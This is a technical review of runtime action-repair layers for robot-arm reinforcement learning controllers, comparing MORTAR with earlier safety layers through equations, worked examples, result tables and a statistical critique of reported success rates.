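The search checks the action before the algorithm scales and clips it. In the example, the action 0.2 passes. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the patch shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and the machine carries out the action 0.1, which the search had already rejected with a score of −0.10.

Any $\alpha$ below about 0.76 would make this repair fall short. The early stop makes this problem more likely because the search ends at the first action that passes, often by a small margin. If the moves all go in the same direction and the score rises along the way, an $\alpha$ of one half or less undoes at least the last move of a two-move repair, and an $\alpha$ of two thirds or less undoes at least the last move of a three-move repair.

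Wang and colleagues call both $\alpha$ and BIM's own increment a "step size", but give a value only for BIM's increment, 0.1. If $\alpha$ were 1, scaling would change nothing. If $\alpha$ were also 0.1, the executed action in the example would be 0.02, with a score of −0.27, barely better than the original.

Clipping can also make the layer carry out a different action from the one it found. With $\alpha = 1$ but an upper bound of 0.1, the layer would again find 0.2 and carry out 0.1. Kurakin and colleagues' version of BIM avoids this by clipping after every step, so it computes each new gradient at an input within the limits.

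A designer could scale and clip inside the loop, so that the search scores the exact action the machine would take. This might require more moves. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each move in the example would add only 0.05. Three moves would reach 0.15, with a score of −0.005, so a fourth would be needed to pass. An option that takes less computation is to score the final action once more, which adds one evaluation, and record or flag the action if it fails.

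A repair that falls short of the threshold can still help by raising the score, from −0.32 to −0.10 in the example. The layer can intervene again at the next step, but repairs don't accumulate because each one starts from the controller's newly proposed action. An early stop shows only that the predictor accepted an action during the search, so counting successful searches would overstate how many executed actions meet the threshold.

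### How far a repair can move the action

The optimisation problem does not penalise distance from the controller's action. If the target in the example is 0.3, two actions reach it exactly, 0.38 and 0.82. Both have the same objective value, although 0.82 is more than twice as far from the original action.

| Choice of action | Action | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's proposal | 0 | −0.32 |
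| Nearest action that passes | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Where BIM stops | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Exact solutions for a target of 0.3 | 0.38 or 0.82 | +0.30 |
| Highest score | 0.60 | +0.40 |

A projection method would search directly for the nearest passing action. BIM ends close to that action only because it starts at the controller's action and stops early. It makes at most three moves of 0.1, so each component changes by at most 0.3 before scaling. A solver that found the exact optimum would usually change the action more.

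Clipping can move an action further than this limit allows. The layer leaves a proposal outside the action bounds unchanged if it passes the threshold, but if the layer repairs it, clipping moves it to the nearest bound, however far away that is.

In an earlier test of the benchmark's controllers, according to *RQ2*, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their actions reduced success by less than 5% on most tasks, but by more on tasks that need precision, such as ball balancing and peg in hole. If MORTAR uses the same units, its largest patch is smaller than a typical disturbance in that test. This comparison is rough because random noise pushes in both directions and partly cancels out over time, while a repair layer may push in the same direction step after step.

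### Why abrupt changes matter

Wang and colleagues introduce $\alpha$ to guard against the instability that sudden changes can cause. A robot arm can't change its motion instantly, the way a classifier can switch labels, because the arm has mass and its motors can change its speed only at a limited rate.

Franka Robotics, which makes the arm that Wang and colleagues simulated, publishes limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in its *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*. A command that breaks one of these limits aborts the motion immediately. For the newer Research 3 model, the joint acceleration limit is 10 rad/s². If an action set a joint's velocity in radians per second, a change of 0.2 spread evenly over one 16.67 ms control period would require an acceleration of 12 rad/s². A repair as large as the one in the example could then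 stop the arm mid-task. Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR only in simulation, so their results don't establish whether repaired commands would stay within the real arm's limits.

Smoothing the commands afterwards only partly solves the problem. Franka provides a rate limiter that adjusts commands to fit the limits, but warns that applying it to a jumpy signal can make the arm unstable. A rate limiter placed after the repair layer would also change the action after the predictor had checked it.

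Frequent small changes can do damage too. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned drone controller whose rapidly oscillating commands overheated the motors and sometimes made the drone impossible to fly. Training for smoother commands cut power consumption by almost 80%. Mysore and colleagues had also tried filtering the commands, but filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural-network controllers. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) reports that smoother control of heating and ventilation reduced equipment switching by 60%.

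Oscillating commands may be a more serious problem on a real robot than simulation suggests. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO controller to move an arm to a target point, a task much like MORTAR's point reaching. In simulation, the controller's commands oscillated strongly, but the arm came within 10 cm of the target every time. The real arm did so in only 8% of attempts, though other differences between the simulator and the robot may have contributed to the drop.

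These researchers made the controller itself smoother, which a repair layer cannot do. The layer can add roughness because it switches on abruptly at the threshold. In the one-dimensional example, a proposal of 0.153 passes and goes through unchanged, while a proposal of 0.152 fails and one move takes it to 0.252. With $\alpha = 1$, a difference of 0.001 in the proposal becomes about 0.1 in the command. When the score is near the threshold, a little sensor noise could switch the repair on and off.

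In their warning about sudden changes, Wang and colleagues cite *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which pairs a learned controller with a safety controller that takes over when it predicts danger. Zhou, Gao and colleagues warn that frequent switching between the two can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance. MORTAR could produce a similar effect by repairing every other action. If the controller kept proposing 0 and the layer changed every other command to 0.2, the joint would receive 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, an oscillation at 30 Hz.

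Reducing $\alpha$ makes such an oscillation smaller but does not prevent it. Smooth motion depends on how much each command changes from the previous one, but $\alpha$ limits only how far a command can move from the controller's current proposal. To limit that change directly, the layer would have to store the last action it sent, but MORTAR's published algorithm uses only the current state and the current proposal.

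## What other ways are there to correct an action with a learned model?

MORTAR predicts the score of a whole run and improves the action in a few gradient steps. Other repair layers predict over a shorter horizon or compute the correction with a single formula. Their designers usually train the controller with the layer in place, which is impossible when an operator receives a controller that can't be retrained.

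The simplest approach is to keep sampling actions from the controller until a learned model accepts one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that resampling is slow and can reduce the reward. It also works only if the controller chooses its actions partly at random. They consider it better to compute a new action that meets the safety constraint and stays close to the proposed one.

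### An exact correction from a one-step model

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety layer meant to keep a controller from ever breaking a safety limit, even while it is still learning. The layer is intended for machines such as data centre cooling units, where temperatures and pressures must always stay below set values. It makes a much narrower prediction than MORTAR's, estimating what a measured quantity will be one time step from now.

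Let $c(s)$ be the quantity in the current state and $s'$ the next state. The model is

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

A neural network takes the state and returns the vector $g(s)$, with one number for each component of the action. Each number estimates how strongly that component affects the quantity. These effects can vary between states, but within a given state the model is linear, so doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

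Training requires only records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random actions for each task and found that a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough. Each record has its own outcome, so there is no need to label hundreds of actions with one final score.

They also found that a more accurate model could make a worse safety layer. Holding one random action fixed throughout each run improved the model's predictions, but the layer performed worse than when they chose a new random action at every step. Changing the action at every step produced more varied data, which contained more information about the effects of different actions.

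The layer uses the model to find the acceptable action nearest to the controller's proposal, $a_0$:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C,$$

where $C$ is the limit. If the proposal already meets the constraint, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit. The shortest way there is straight along $g$, because any sideways movement adds distance without changing the prediction. The solution must therefore have the form $a^* = a_0 - \lambda g$. Substituting this into $c + g^\top a^* = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

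$$\lambda = \left[\frac{c + g^\top a_0 - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the model predicts the proposal will exceed the limit. The symbol $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative values with zero, so the correction is zero when none is needed.

Suppose a ball is 0.20 m from the centre of a tray, the limit is 0.25 m, and the action has two components whose effects on the distance are $g = (0.3, 0.1)$. The controller proposes $(0.4, -0.1)$. The predicted distance is $0.20 + 0.12 - 0.01 = 0.31$ m, which is 0.06 m too far. Since $g^\top g = 0.10$, $\lambda = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6$ and the new action is $(0.22, -0.16)$, with a predicted distance of 0.25 m. The correction takes a few multiplications and no search.

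With several limits, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest one. This gives the exact answer if at most one limit restricts the final action. This condition can fail in a corner, where a robot might need to turn away from two walls at once. Dalal and colleagues argue that a robot usually has only one nearest obstacle, and corners caused no trouble in their tests. For other cases, they suggest modelling the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single quantity. A general solver could handle cases where several limits restrict the action at once, but it would need more computing time.

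The nearest safe action is not always the best one for the task. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* criticises projection in general because projection minimises the distance between the original and corrected actions and ignores the effect on long-term performance. For a car approaching an obstacle, braking and swerving might be equally small changes, but only swerving gets the car to its destination.

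*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) describes the alternative of choosing the safe action with the highest expected long-term reward. This optimization problem is generally nonconvex, so a search can return an action that is better than similar ones but not the best available.

### Zero violations, with a margin

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the controller had to keep a ball close to a moving target, and in the other two it had to steer a spaceship to a target between walls. The layer was active throughout the controller's training. In 10 repetitions of each task, none of the evaluation runs ended in a violation.

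Without the layer, many did. Penalising the controller for approaching the boundary did not solve the problem at any of the six distances tested. On the spaceship tasks, the controller learned to reach the target only with the layer, because without it, hitting a wall ended the run too early.

Predicting one step ahead was enough partly because the layer started correcting before the ball or spaceship reached the real limit. The ball was allowed between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer enforced limits of 0.1 and 0.9. In the spaceship's 1-unit-wide corridor, the layer kept a gap of 0.05 from each wall. A spaceship steered by thrust cannot stop at once, so a layer that predicted only one step ahead, with no margin, could detect a collision too late to prevent it. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to physical systems in which adjusting one or a few actions can restore safety.

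They had first tried something closer to MORTAR, a general neural network that takes both the state and the action, with gradient descent to correct the action. It did produce safe actions, but they rejected it for four reasons:

- Running gradient descent at every control step takes a lot of computation and is awkward to implement.
- The components of the action can have gradients of very different sizes, which makes the search slow and unstable unless the step size is chosen carefully.
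- The search may stop at a local minimum, whereas the formula gives the best solution for the linear model.
- Each constraint adds a penalty weight that someone has to tune.

### Gradient steps on a safety critic

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, returned to gradient descent in order to look further ahead. Their Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) uses a safety critic. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state or action, and a safety critic does the same for a safety cost. Here each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The critic estimates

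$$Q_c(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_{t+k}\right],$$

where $c_{t+k}$ is the cost $k$ steps from now and the discount $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later costs less weight.

The layer corrects any action for which the estimate exceeds 0.1. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead adds $0.99^k$ to the cost, so even one 229 steps away is enough to trigger a correction. An 11% chance of a violation at the current step is also enough. The estimate combines how likely violations are, how soon they will happen and how many there will be.

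Zhang and colleagues train the critic to predict, for each recorded step, the cost of that step plus 0.99 times the critic's own estimate for the next step. These targets therefore don't count past violations against later actions, whereas MORTAR's labels do. The drawback is that errors in the critic's estimates also enter its training targets.

A safety critic also offers a way to separate the effect of the action from that of the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost advantage as

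$$A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) - V_C(s),$$

where $V_C(s)$ is the expected future cost in that state when the controller acts as usual. A positive value means that the action is more dangerous than expected for the state. For a ball already rolling off the tray, both terms are high and the advantage may be close to zero.

USL improves the action step by step:

$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\bigl[Q_c(s, a^k) - \delta\bigr]^+.$$

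The threshold $\delta$ is 0.1 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.05. $Z_k$ is the size of the largest component of the gradient, so each step moves the most influential component of the action by 0.05 and the others by proportionally less. The search ends when the estimated cost reaches the threshold or after 20 steps, which are enough to bring a component from its full strength of 1 to 0.

In the ball example, with the linear prediction in place of the critic, USL's rule would take four steps and change the action by $(-0.20, -0.07)$. The exact correction was $(-0.18, -0.06)$. MORTAR's rule, which moves every component by 0.1 at each step, would take two steps and change the action by $(-0.20, -0.20)$. It would move the less influential component three times as far as USL's rule would.

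Dividing by $Z_k$ partly solves the problem of badly scaled gradients. The step size no longer depends on how steep the critic is, so one setting can work in many states. Gradients still differ in size between components, so a component with a very small gradient hardly moves.

Zhang and colleagues also reduced the tuning by using the same threshold, step size and maximum number of steps on all six of their tasks. On a desktop computer, the controller with up to 20 correction steps took 2.5 ms, fast enough for 400 actions per second. The controller alone took 0.5 ms, and with Dalal and colleagues' layer it took 0.8 ms.

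Most corrections needed far fewer than 20 steps. In the SpeedLimit task, a simulated four-legged robot earns more reward for running faster but must stay below a speed limit. Five steps were enough for most decisions in this task. Without correction steps, the controller did not reach zero violations, even though its training had taken safety into account.

### How USL compared with other methods

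Zhang and colleagues compared USL with four other safety methods and an unconstrained controller. The table shows the share of time steps with a violation after training, for five of the six tasks. Feasible Actor-Critic applies a state-dependent penalty to unsafe behaviour during training but does not correct actions afterwards.

| Task | Unconstrained | One-step safety layer | Feasible Actor-Critic | USL |
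|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit (running robot) | 95.34% | 12.73% | 1.07% | 0.63% |
| Stabilization (cart and pole) | 12.89% | 6.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| PathTracking (drone) | 48.40% | 18.79% | 6.33% | 0.17% |
| PandaPush (robot arm) | 12.56% | 6.28% | 3.48% | 0.17% |
| SafeDriving (car) | 3.81% | 2.59% | 0.66% | 0.85% |

USL had the fewest violations on four of these tasks and close to the fewest on the fifth. It sometimes earned a lower return than the unconstrained controller. On SpeedLimit it earned 966 rather than 1,382, although much of that difference is unavoidable when the reward favours breaking the rule. On PathTracking its return was only about 3% lower.

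The comparison puts the one-step layer at a disadvantage. Dalal and colleagues designed it for quantities that change gradually, such as the distance to a wall. Zhang and colleagues gave every method a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a violation occurs, so it does not reflect how close the machine is to the limit beforehand. They also trained the linear model alongside the controller instead of training it on random actions first. They attribute the layer's poor results to errors in the linear approximation and to looking only one step ahead, but the 0-to-1 cost may also have contributed.

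### What correction achieves on its own

A search that starts far from any safe action may never reach one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient steps don't always reach even a local optimum, so they train the controller to propose actions that are already nearly safe. The training objective adds a penalty of five times the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds the threshold.

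To see how much each part contributed, they tested the correction and the safety-aware training separately. These are again shares of time steps with a violation:

| Version | SpeedLimit | PathTracking |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 95.34% | 24.20% |
| Correction alone | 38.87% | 0.62% |
| Safety-aware training alone | 5.05% | 0.49% |
| Both | 0.63% | 0.09% |

(For the unconstrained controller on PathTracking, this figure is half the one in their main comparison, and they don't explain the difference.)

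On SpeedLimit, correction alone left violations in more than a third of steps. A controller rewarded for speed keeps proposing actions that are far from safe, and the layer has to correct them at every step. Training alone left far fewer violations, and adding correction removed almost nine-tenths of those.

On PathTracking, where the unconstrained actions were closer to safe ones, correction alone was nearly as effective as training alone, but it reduced the return to 212, compared with 242 for the full method.

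Correction is the only option for a sealed controller. These results suggest that correction alone works best when the controller is already nearly safe and its reward does not conflict with the rule. The robot-arm controllers in Wang and colleagues' tests mostly fit that description.

### Later tests of both layers

In a driving study from September 2026, USL was still the best of the older safety methods, but a newer one had less than half as many violations. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, simulated a car crossing junctions without traffic lights, both in ordinary traffic and on left turns through dense traffic. They counted one violation for each run that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules, so their figures are not comparable with the shares of time steps above.

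| Method | Success, ordinary | Violations, ordinary | Success, dense | Violations, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no safety method | 75.4% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 35.3% |
| One-step safety layer | 77.3% | 22.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% |
| USL | 88.5% | 11.5% | 81.6% | 16.5% |
| New method (RUDC-T) | 92.3% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 7.9% |

The one-step layer had slightly more violations than the controller with no safety method, but the difference was well within the variation between results. The standard deviations in ordinary traffic were 14.5 and 10.7 percentage points. A cautious interpretation is that the layer didn't help. USL's advantage over the unprotected controller was larger than this difference, and its results varied less.

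RUDC-T combines a group of critics, which focus on the worst quarter of possible outcomes, with a filter based on equations of the car's motion. The filter becomes stricter when the critics' estimates diverge. When the filter's strictness was fixed, the car got stuck and ran out of time in 86% of runs in ordinary traffic.

The new method has its own drawbacks. The car averaged 7.3 m/s with it, compared with 8.7 m/s with USL, and each decision took an average of 21.88 ms on a more powerful computer. That is fast enough for a car that makes 10 decisions a second, but too slow for a controller running at 60 Hz.

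How well the layers work also depends on the robot. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared both layers in *GUARD*, using the same underlying controller, trained with TRPO, across a range of simulated robots. The one-step linear model was highly effective on a drone (four action components) and a three-joint arm (three). On a four-legged robot with eight, it led to a large increase in violations, which they attribute to the robot's strongly nonlinear motion. Both layers generally struggled on complex robots. On arms, however, they did well in both reward and safety, while methods that relied on penalties during training had trouble learning the task.

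*GUARD* describes USL only as a correction to the controller's action and doesn't mention the safety-aware training. If the benchmark's version also left out that training, USL's weak results on complex robots would be consistent with the 38.87% that Zhang and colleagues measured for correction alone.

### A half-second horizon for a walking robot

A legged robot may make a mistake, such as scuffing a foot, and fall several steps later. A one-step prediction can miss that danger, while a prediction over the whole run covers many events that the present action hardly affects. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) chose a fixed horizon between the two. Their critic estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, will stay upright for the next $H$ steps.

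They label each recorded step "unsafe" if a fall follows within the horizon and "safe" otherwise, so the early part of a run that ends in a fall counts as safe. Unsafe steps further from the fall get less weight in training because it is less certain that they were already dangerous. A step 25 steps before the fall gets about 28% of the weight given to the fall.

Because falls become rare as the controller improves, Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. This gives the critic enough failures to learn from without adding noise to every run, but it also makes failures far more common in training than in use.

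One method trains five critics and averages the two lowest estimates, the most pessimistic 40%, so a single overconfident critic can't make a dangerous action look safe. The spread of the five estimates shows how uncertain the prediction is.

Their layer does not wait for the predicted safety to fall below a fixed threshold. It limits how quickly the prediction may drop from one step to the next. With their settings, the new estimate must satisfy

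$$h_{\text{new}} \ge 0.5\,h_{\text{old}} + 0.25.$$

If the previous estimate was 0.9, the next action must keep it at 0.70 or above. If it was 0.6, the minimum is 0.55. If it was 0.3, the action must raise it to at least 0.40. The layer can therefore react to a sudden loss of safety while the estimate is still well above 0.5.

To correct an action, the layer approximates the critic by a straight line around the controller's proposal. This allows a closed-form correction like that of Dalal and colleagues, without forcing the network itself to be linear in the action. If $b$ is the amount by which the proposal falls short of the requirement and $g$ is the gradient of the predicted safety with respect to the action, the new action is

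$$a^* = a_0 + \frac{[b]^+}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; g.$$

Apart from the term $\sigma^2/\lambda_s$, this is the same projection as before, with the sign reversed because the layer now raises safety instead of lowering a cost. The term comes from slack, which lets the action miss the requirement by a small amount. The layer allows more slack when the critics disagree more, measured by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and the constant $\lambda_s = 1000$ keeps the slack small.

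The slack usually makes almost no difference. If the critics output probabilities, $\sigma$ is at most about 0.5 and the extra term at most about 0.00025. With $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 0.10$, as in the ball example, this reduces the correction by at most about 0.25%. The slack matters when the gradient is close to zero. With a shortfall of 0.06 and a gradient of length 0.01, the plain formula would change the action by 6 units. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the slack reduces this change to about 3.2 units, which is still too large for a machine whose actions range from −1 to 1.

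This method avoids most of the problems that led Dalal and colleagues to reject gradient descent. It needs only one gradient per step and no step size, and it finds the exact optimum of the approximated problem. But that optimum may be wrong for the real critic, particularly when the correction is large. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues warn that an earlier method, which also projects actions with a linearised critic, has an approximation error that is usually too large to ignore. The new method also has more settings to tune, including the horizon, the weights of four training terms and the number of critics.

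Ju and colleagues train the controller with PPO while the layer is active and penalize it for proposing actions that differ from the corrected ones, so that it learns to propose actions that need little correction.

They tested the method with random action noise and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. The plain PPO controller's success rate collapsed even when action noise was infrequent. As disturbances became more frequent, the new method generally kept a higher success rate than both plain PPO and PPO with a learned one-step safety filter. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of training the controller with it.

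They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results. With a horizon of one step, the layer missed dangers that developed slowly. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. The layer therefore intervened more often, which lowered the return and, in some conditions, the success rate.

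When the robot was pushed, the critic correctly classified only 62% of cases on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, judged on the last five steps of each run. A rival fall predictor, SafeFall, had similar accuracy, at 62% and 55%. The main difference was that the critic warned of a fall earlier, 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall. When Ju and colleagues used each predictor in a safety layer, theirs kept the pushed robot upright more often. They argue that an estimate that declines gradually leaves time for small corrections, while one that drops just before the fall requires large, abrupt ones.

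Another version predicted the next state with the simulator's own physics and then rated that state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the physics model no longer matched the robot's motion. In one run, the predicted safety fell to about 0.5 while the true next state still rated close to 1, and the layer made needless corrections. A critic that took the state and action directly performed better under pushes, but the physics-based version performed better when action noise was frequent.

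The table sets these methods beside MORTAR, the only one of the four whose designers left an existing controller as it was.

| Method | What it predicts | How far ahead | How it changes the action | Is the controller trained with the layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | Measured quantities that have safety limits | One step | Exact projection using a linear model | Yes in the tests, but not required |
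| USL (Zhang and colleagues) | Discounted future safety cost | No fixed end; a certain violation 229 steps away still triggers a correction | Up to 20 normalised gradient steps | Yes |
| Fixed-horizon critic (Ju and colleagues) | Probability of not falling | 25 steps in the best version | One closed-form correction with slack | Yes |
| MORTAR (Wang and colleagues) | Final robustness score | To the end of the run | Up to three gradient steps of equal size for every component | No |

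## How much does repair improve a controller in experiments?

In tests by Wang and colleagues, MORTAR raised a controller's success rate by at most eight percentage points, and usually by three or fewer. Most of the controllers already succeeded in nearly every run, which left little room for improvement. The larger gains came under stricter rules, which the controllers broke more often, and on peg insertion, the hardest task under the standard rules.

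### The tasks and their rules

The tests used a simulated seven-joint Franka arm in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's physics simulator. Engineers widely use the simulator when they need realism, and *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes applications from warehouse vehicles to surgery.

Wang and colleagues took five tasks and their rules, which they call the standard rules, from the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. For three of the tasks, they also wrote a strict rule by reducing the permitted distance.

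| Task | Rule | Standard limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching | The arm's finger comes within the limit of a target point at least once | 24 cm | 6 cm |
| Cube stacking | The cube comes within the limit of its place on another cube at least once | 2.4 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Peg in hole | The peg stays within the limit of the hole from time 4 to time 5 | 12 cm | none |
| Ball balancing | The ball stays within the limit of the tray's centre from time 1 to time 5 | 25 cm | 10 cm |
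| Ball catching | The ball comes within the limit of a box-shaped tool at least once | 10 cm | none |

The cube-stacking rule also includes a condition on the cube's height. Peg insertion and ball catching have no strict version because the peg is either in the hole or not, and the ball is either caught or not.

The tasks are difficult for different reasons. Peg insertion needs precise control of the peg's position and angle. In ball balancing, the arm can move the ball only by tilting the tray. In ball catching, the arm has to respond to a ball already in flight.

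The benchmark has three more tasks: pushing a ball, opening a door and placing a cloth. Leaving out door opening was a missed opportunity. *RQ2* reports that the PPO controller opened the door in 89% of trials, so door opening was one of the few tasks on which a repair layer could have shown a clear gain under the standard rules.

### Success rates with and without repair

For each task, Wang and colleagues tested one PPO controller and one TRPO controller. They ran each controller alone, with MORTAR, and with the 2018 safety layer by Dalal and colleagues, which corrects actions using a linear one-step model. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

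| Task and rule | PPO alone | PPO, safety layer | PPO, MORTAR | TRPO alone | TRPO, safety layer | TRPO, MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching, standard | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube stacking, standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, standard | 82% | 74% | 86% | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Ball balancing, standard | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 93% or 100% |
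| Ball catching, standard | 100% | 70% | 100% | 97% | 60% | 99% |
| Point reaching, strict | 66% | 60% | 69% | 71% | 21% | 73% |
| Cube stacking, strict | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Ball balancing, strict | 21% | 20% | 29% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Under the standard rules, eight of the ten controllers succeeded at least 97% of the time without repair. For the other two, the peg controllers, MORTAR reduced failures per hundred runs from eight to two with TRPO and from eighteen to fourteen with PPO.

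Controllers failed more often under the strict rules, but in most cases MORTAR removed only a small share of the failures. It removed the largest share in PPO cube stacking, where failures fell from 14% to 8% of runs. The PPO ball-balancing controller improved by the most percentage points but still broke the strict rule in 71% of runs after repair. In point reaching, MORTAR removed less than a tenth of each controller's failures.

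Needless repairs seem to have done little harm to the PPO ball-balancing controller's performance. The controller fails so rarely that most alarms about it are probably false, yet its success rate stayed about the same with repair. The number of actions that the layer changed would help to confirm this, but the published results include only success rates and computing times.

### How much of the gain could be chance

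Wang and colleagues don't state how many test episodes each success rate is based on. They mention "over 300 experiment runs", which probably counts whole evaluations rather than episodes. For each of 16 combinations of task, controller and rule, they tested seven versions (the controller alone, the safety layer, MORTAR, and four versions with other optimisation algorithms). With three seeds, that makes 336 evaluations.

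The benchmark's own tests used 100 trials per controller. If the success rates here also came from 100 episodes, a rate of 86% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A gain is even less certain because it is the difference between two such rates. The table gives the standard errors of the four largest gains, assuming a total of either 100 episodes or 300 (100 for each seed).

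| Result | Gain | Standard error, 100 episodes | Standard error, 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO peg in hole, standard | 4 points | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| TRPO peg in hole, standard | 6 points | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| PPO cube stacking, strict | 6 points | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| PPO ball balancing, strict | 8 points | 6.1 | 3.5 |

Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. With 100 episodes, none of the four differences clearly reaches that threshold. With 300, all but the first do, although the largest of 16 results tends to overstate the true effect.

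*RQ2* gives a rate of 85% for the benchmark's PPO peg controller without repair, while Wang and colleagues give 82% for theirs. If both tested the same controller, its rate differed by three points between the two tests, almost as much as the four-point gain from MORTAR.

The results taken together are stronger evidence than any single figure. Excluding the disputed TRPO ball-balancing result, eight of the ten controllers improved under at least one rule and none got worse. If repair had no effect and each of those eight rates was equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise in only about 1 in 256 experiments. MORTAR therefore probably gives a small average benefit, unless its designers tuned its settings on the runs they used to test it.

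The study used ten controllers, one for each combination of task and training method, so the seeds capture uncertainty from the simulation but not from training. A second PPO controller for peg insertion might fail in different ways, and repair might help it more or less than it helped the first.

Small test samples are common in robotics. Introducing its RoboLab benchmark, NVIDIA says that most published benchmarks use too few runs to compare two controllers reliably. It calculates that a 90% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9% over 70 runs, and of 88.0% to 91.8% over 1,030 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 82% to 86%, a test would need about 1,300 episodes with the layer and 1,300 without it. That is feasible in Isaac Sim, which can run many copies of a task at once. An example command on the benchmark's *replication package* page trains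 a controller in 1,024 copies.

Starting the repaired and unrepaired controllers from the same positions would make the comparison more precise. It would also show whether a net gain of four runs in a hundred meant that repair fixed four runs and caused none to fail, or fixed ten and caused six to fail.

### Two inconsistencies in the results

For TRPO ball balancing under the standard rule, Wang and colleagues report that MORTAR succeeded in 93% of runs in the comparison with the safety layer, but in 100% in the comparison with other optimisation algorithms. If the 93% figure is correct, repair caused failures in 7% of runs, whereas the controller never failed without it.

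The 93% figure is probably a mistake. With MORTAR, the same controller met the strict rule in 99% of runs, and any run that keeps the ball within the strict limit of 10 cm from the centre also keeps it within the standard limit of 25 cm. Success under the standard rule should be at least 99%, apart from random variation between tests. The accompanying text also calls MORTAR the best method on every task under the standard rules, which is true only if the figure is 100%.

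The second inconsistency concerns the strict rules. According to the text, MORTAR was the best method in every case except TRPO cube stacking. But the results show that in TRPO ball balancing, the older safety layer reached 100% and MORTAR 99%. MORTAR therefore led in four of the six strict comparisons, not five, although a one-point difference means little by itself. It improved on the unrepaired controller in five of the six.

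### Why the strict results are hard to explain

The predictors learned from scores under the standard rules, so they would need a higher threshold to detect strict violations, 0.15 m for ball balancing and 0.18 m for point reaching. Wang and colleagues give a threshold of 0 for all tasks and mention no other value for the strict tests.

With a threshold of 0, a perfect predictor would flag only violations of the standard rule, and each controller in the strict tests broke that rule in at most about 2% of runs. Repairing all of those runs could therefore have raised the strict success rate by at most about two percentage points. The actual gain was larger in four of the six cases, reaching eight points for PPO ball balancing.

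False alarms could account for the difference. The predictor learned from noisy runs and is probably too pessimistic. If it wrongly predicts that a ball will roll more than 25 cm from the centre, the layer adjusts the action in a way that should bring the ball closer. This repair is unnecessary under the standard rule but may help the run satisfy the strict one. Chance or a higher threshold that the published description leaves out could also explain some of the gain.

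Raising the threshold might not be enough to enforce a strict rule, because the predictors may be too inaccurate. If the scores are in metres, the typical error (root mean squared error) for PPO point reaching was 0.18 m, as large as the difference between the two limits. For PPO cube stacking it was 0.29 m, while the strict rule tightens the limit by only 0.012 m. Again, a few very large errors may account for much of these averages. A direct test would be to train a second predictor on strict scores. This requires no new recordings, because the designer can recalculate each recorded run's score under the strict limit.

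### Was the older safety layer a fair opponent?

The 2018 safety layer made the controller worse in 10 of the 16 comparisons and better in three. The largest losses were 50 points on point reaching with TRPO under the strict rule, and 30 and 37 points on ball catching. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layer's linear model cannot represent such complicated motion. That may partly explain the losses, but the layer was also poorly suited to most of the tasks.

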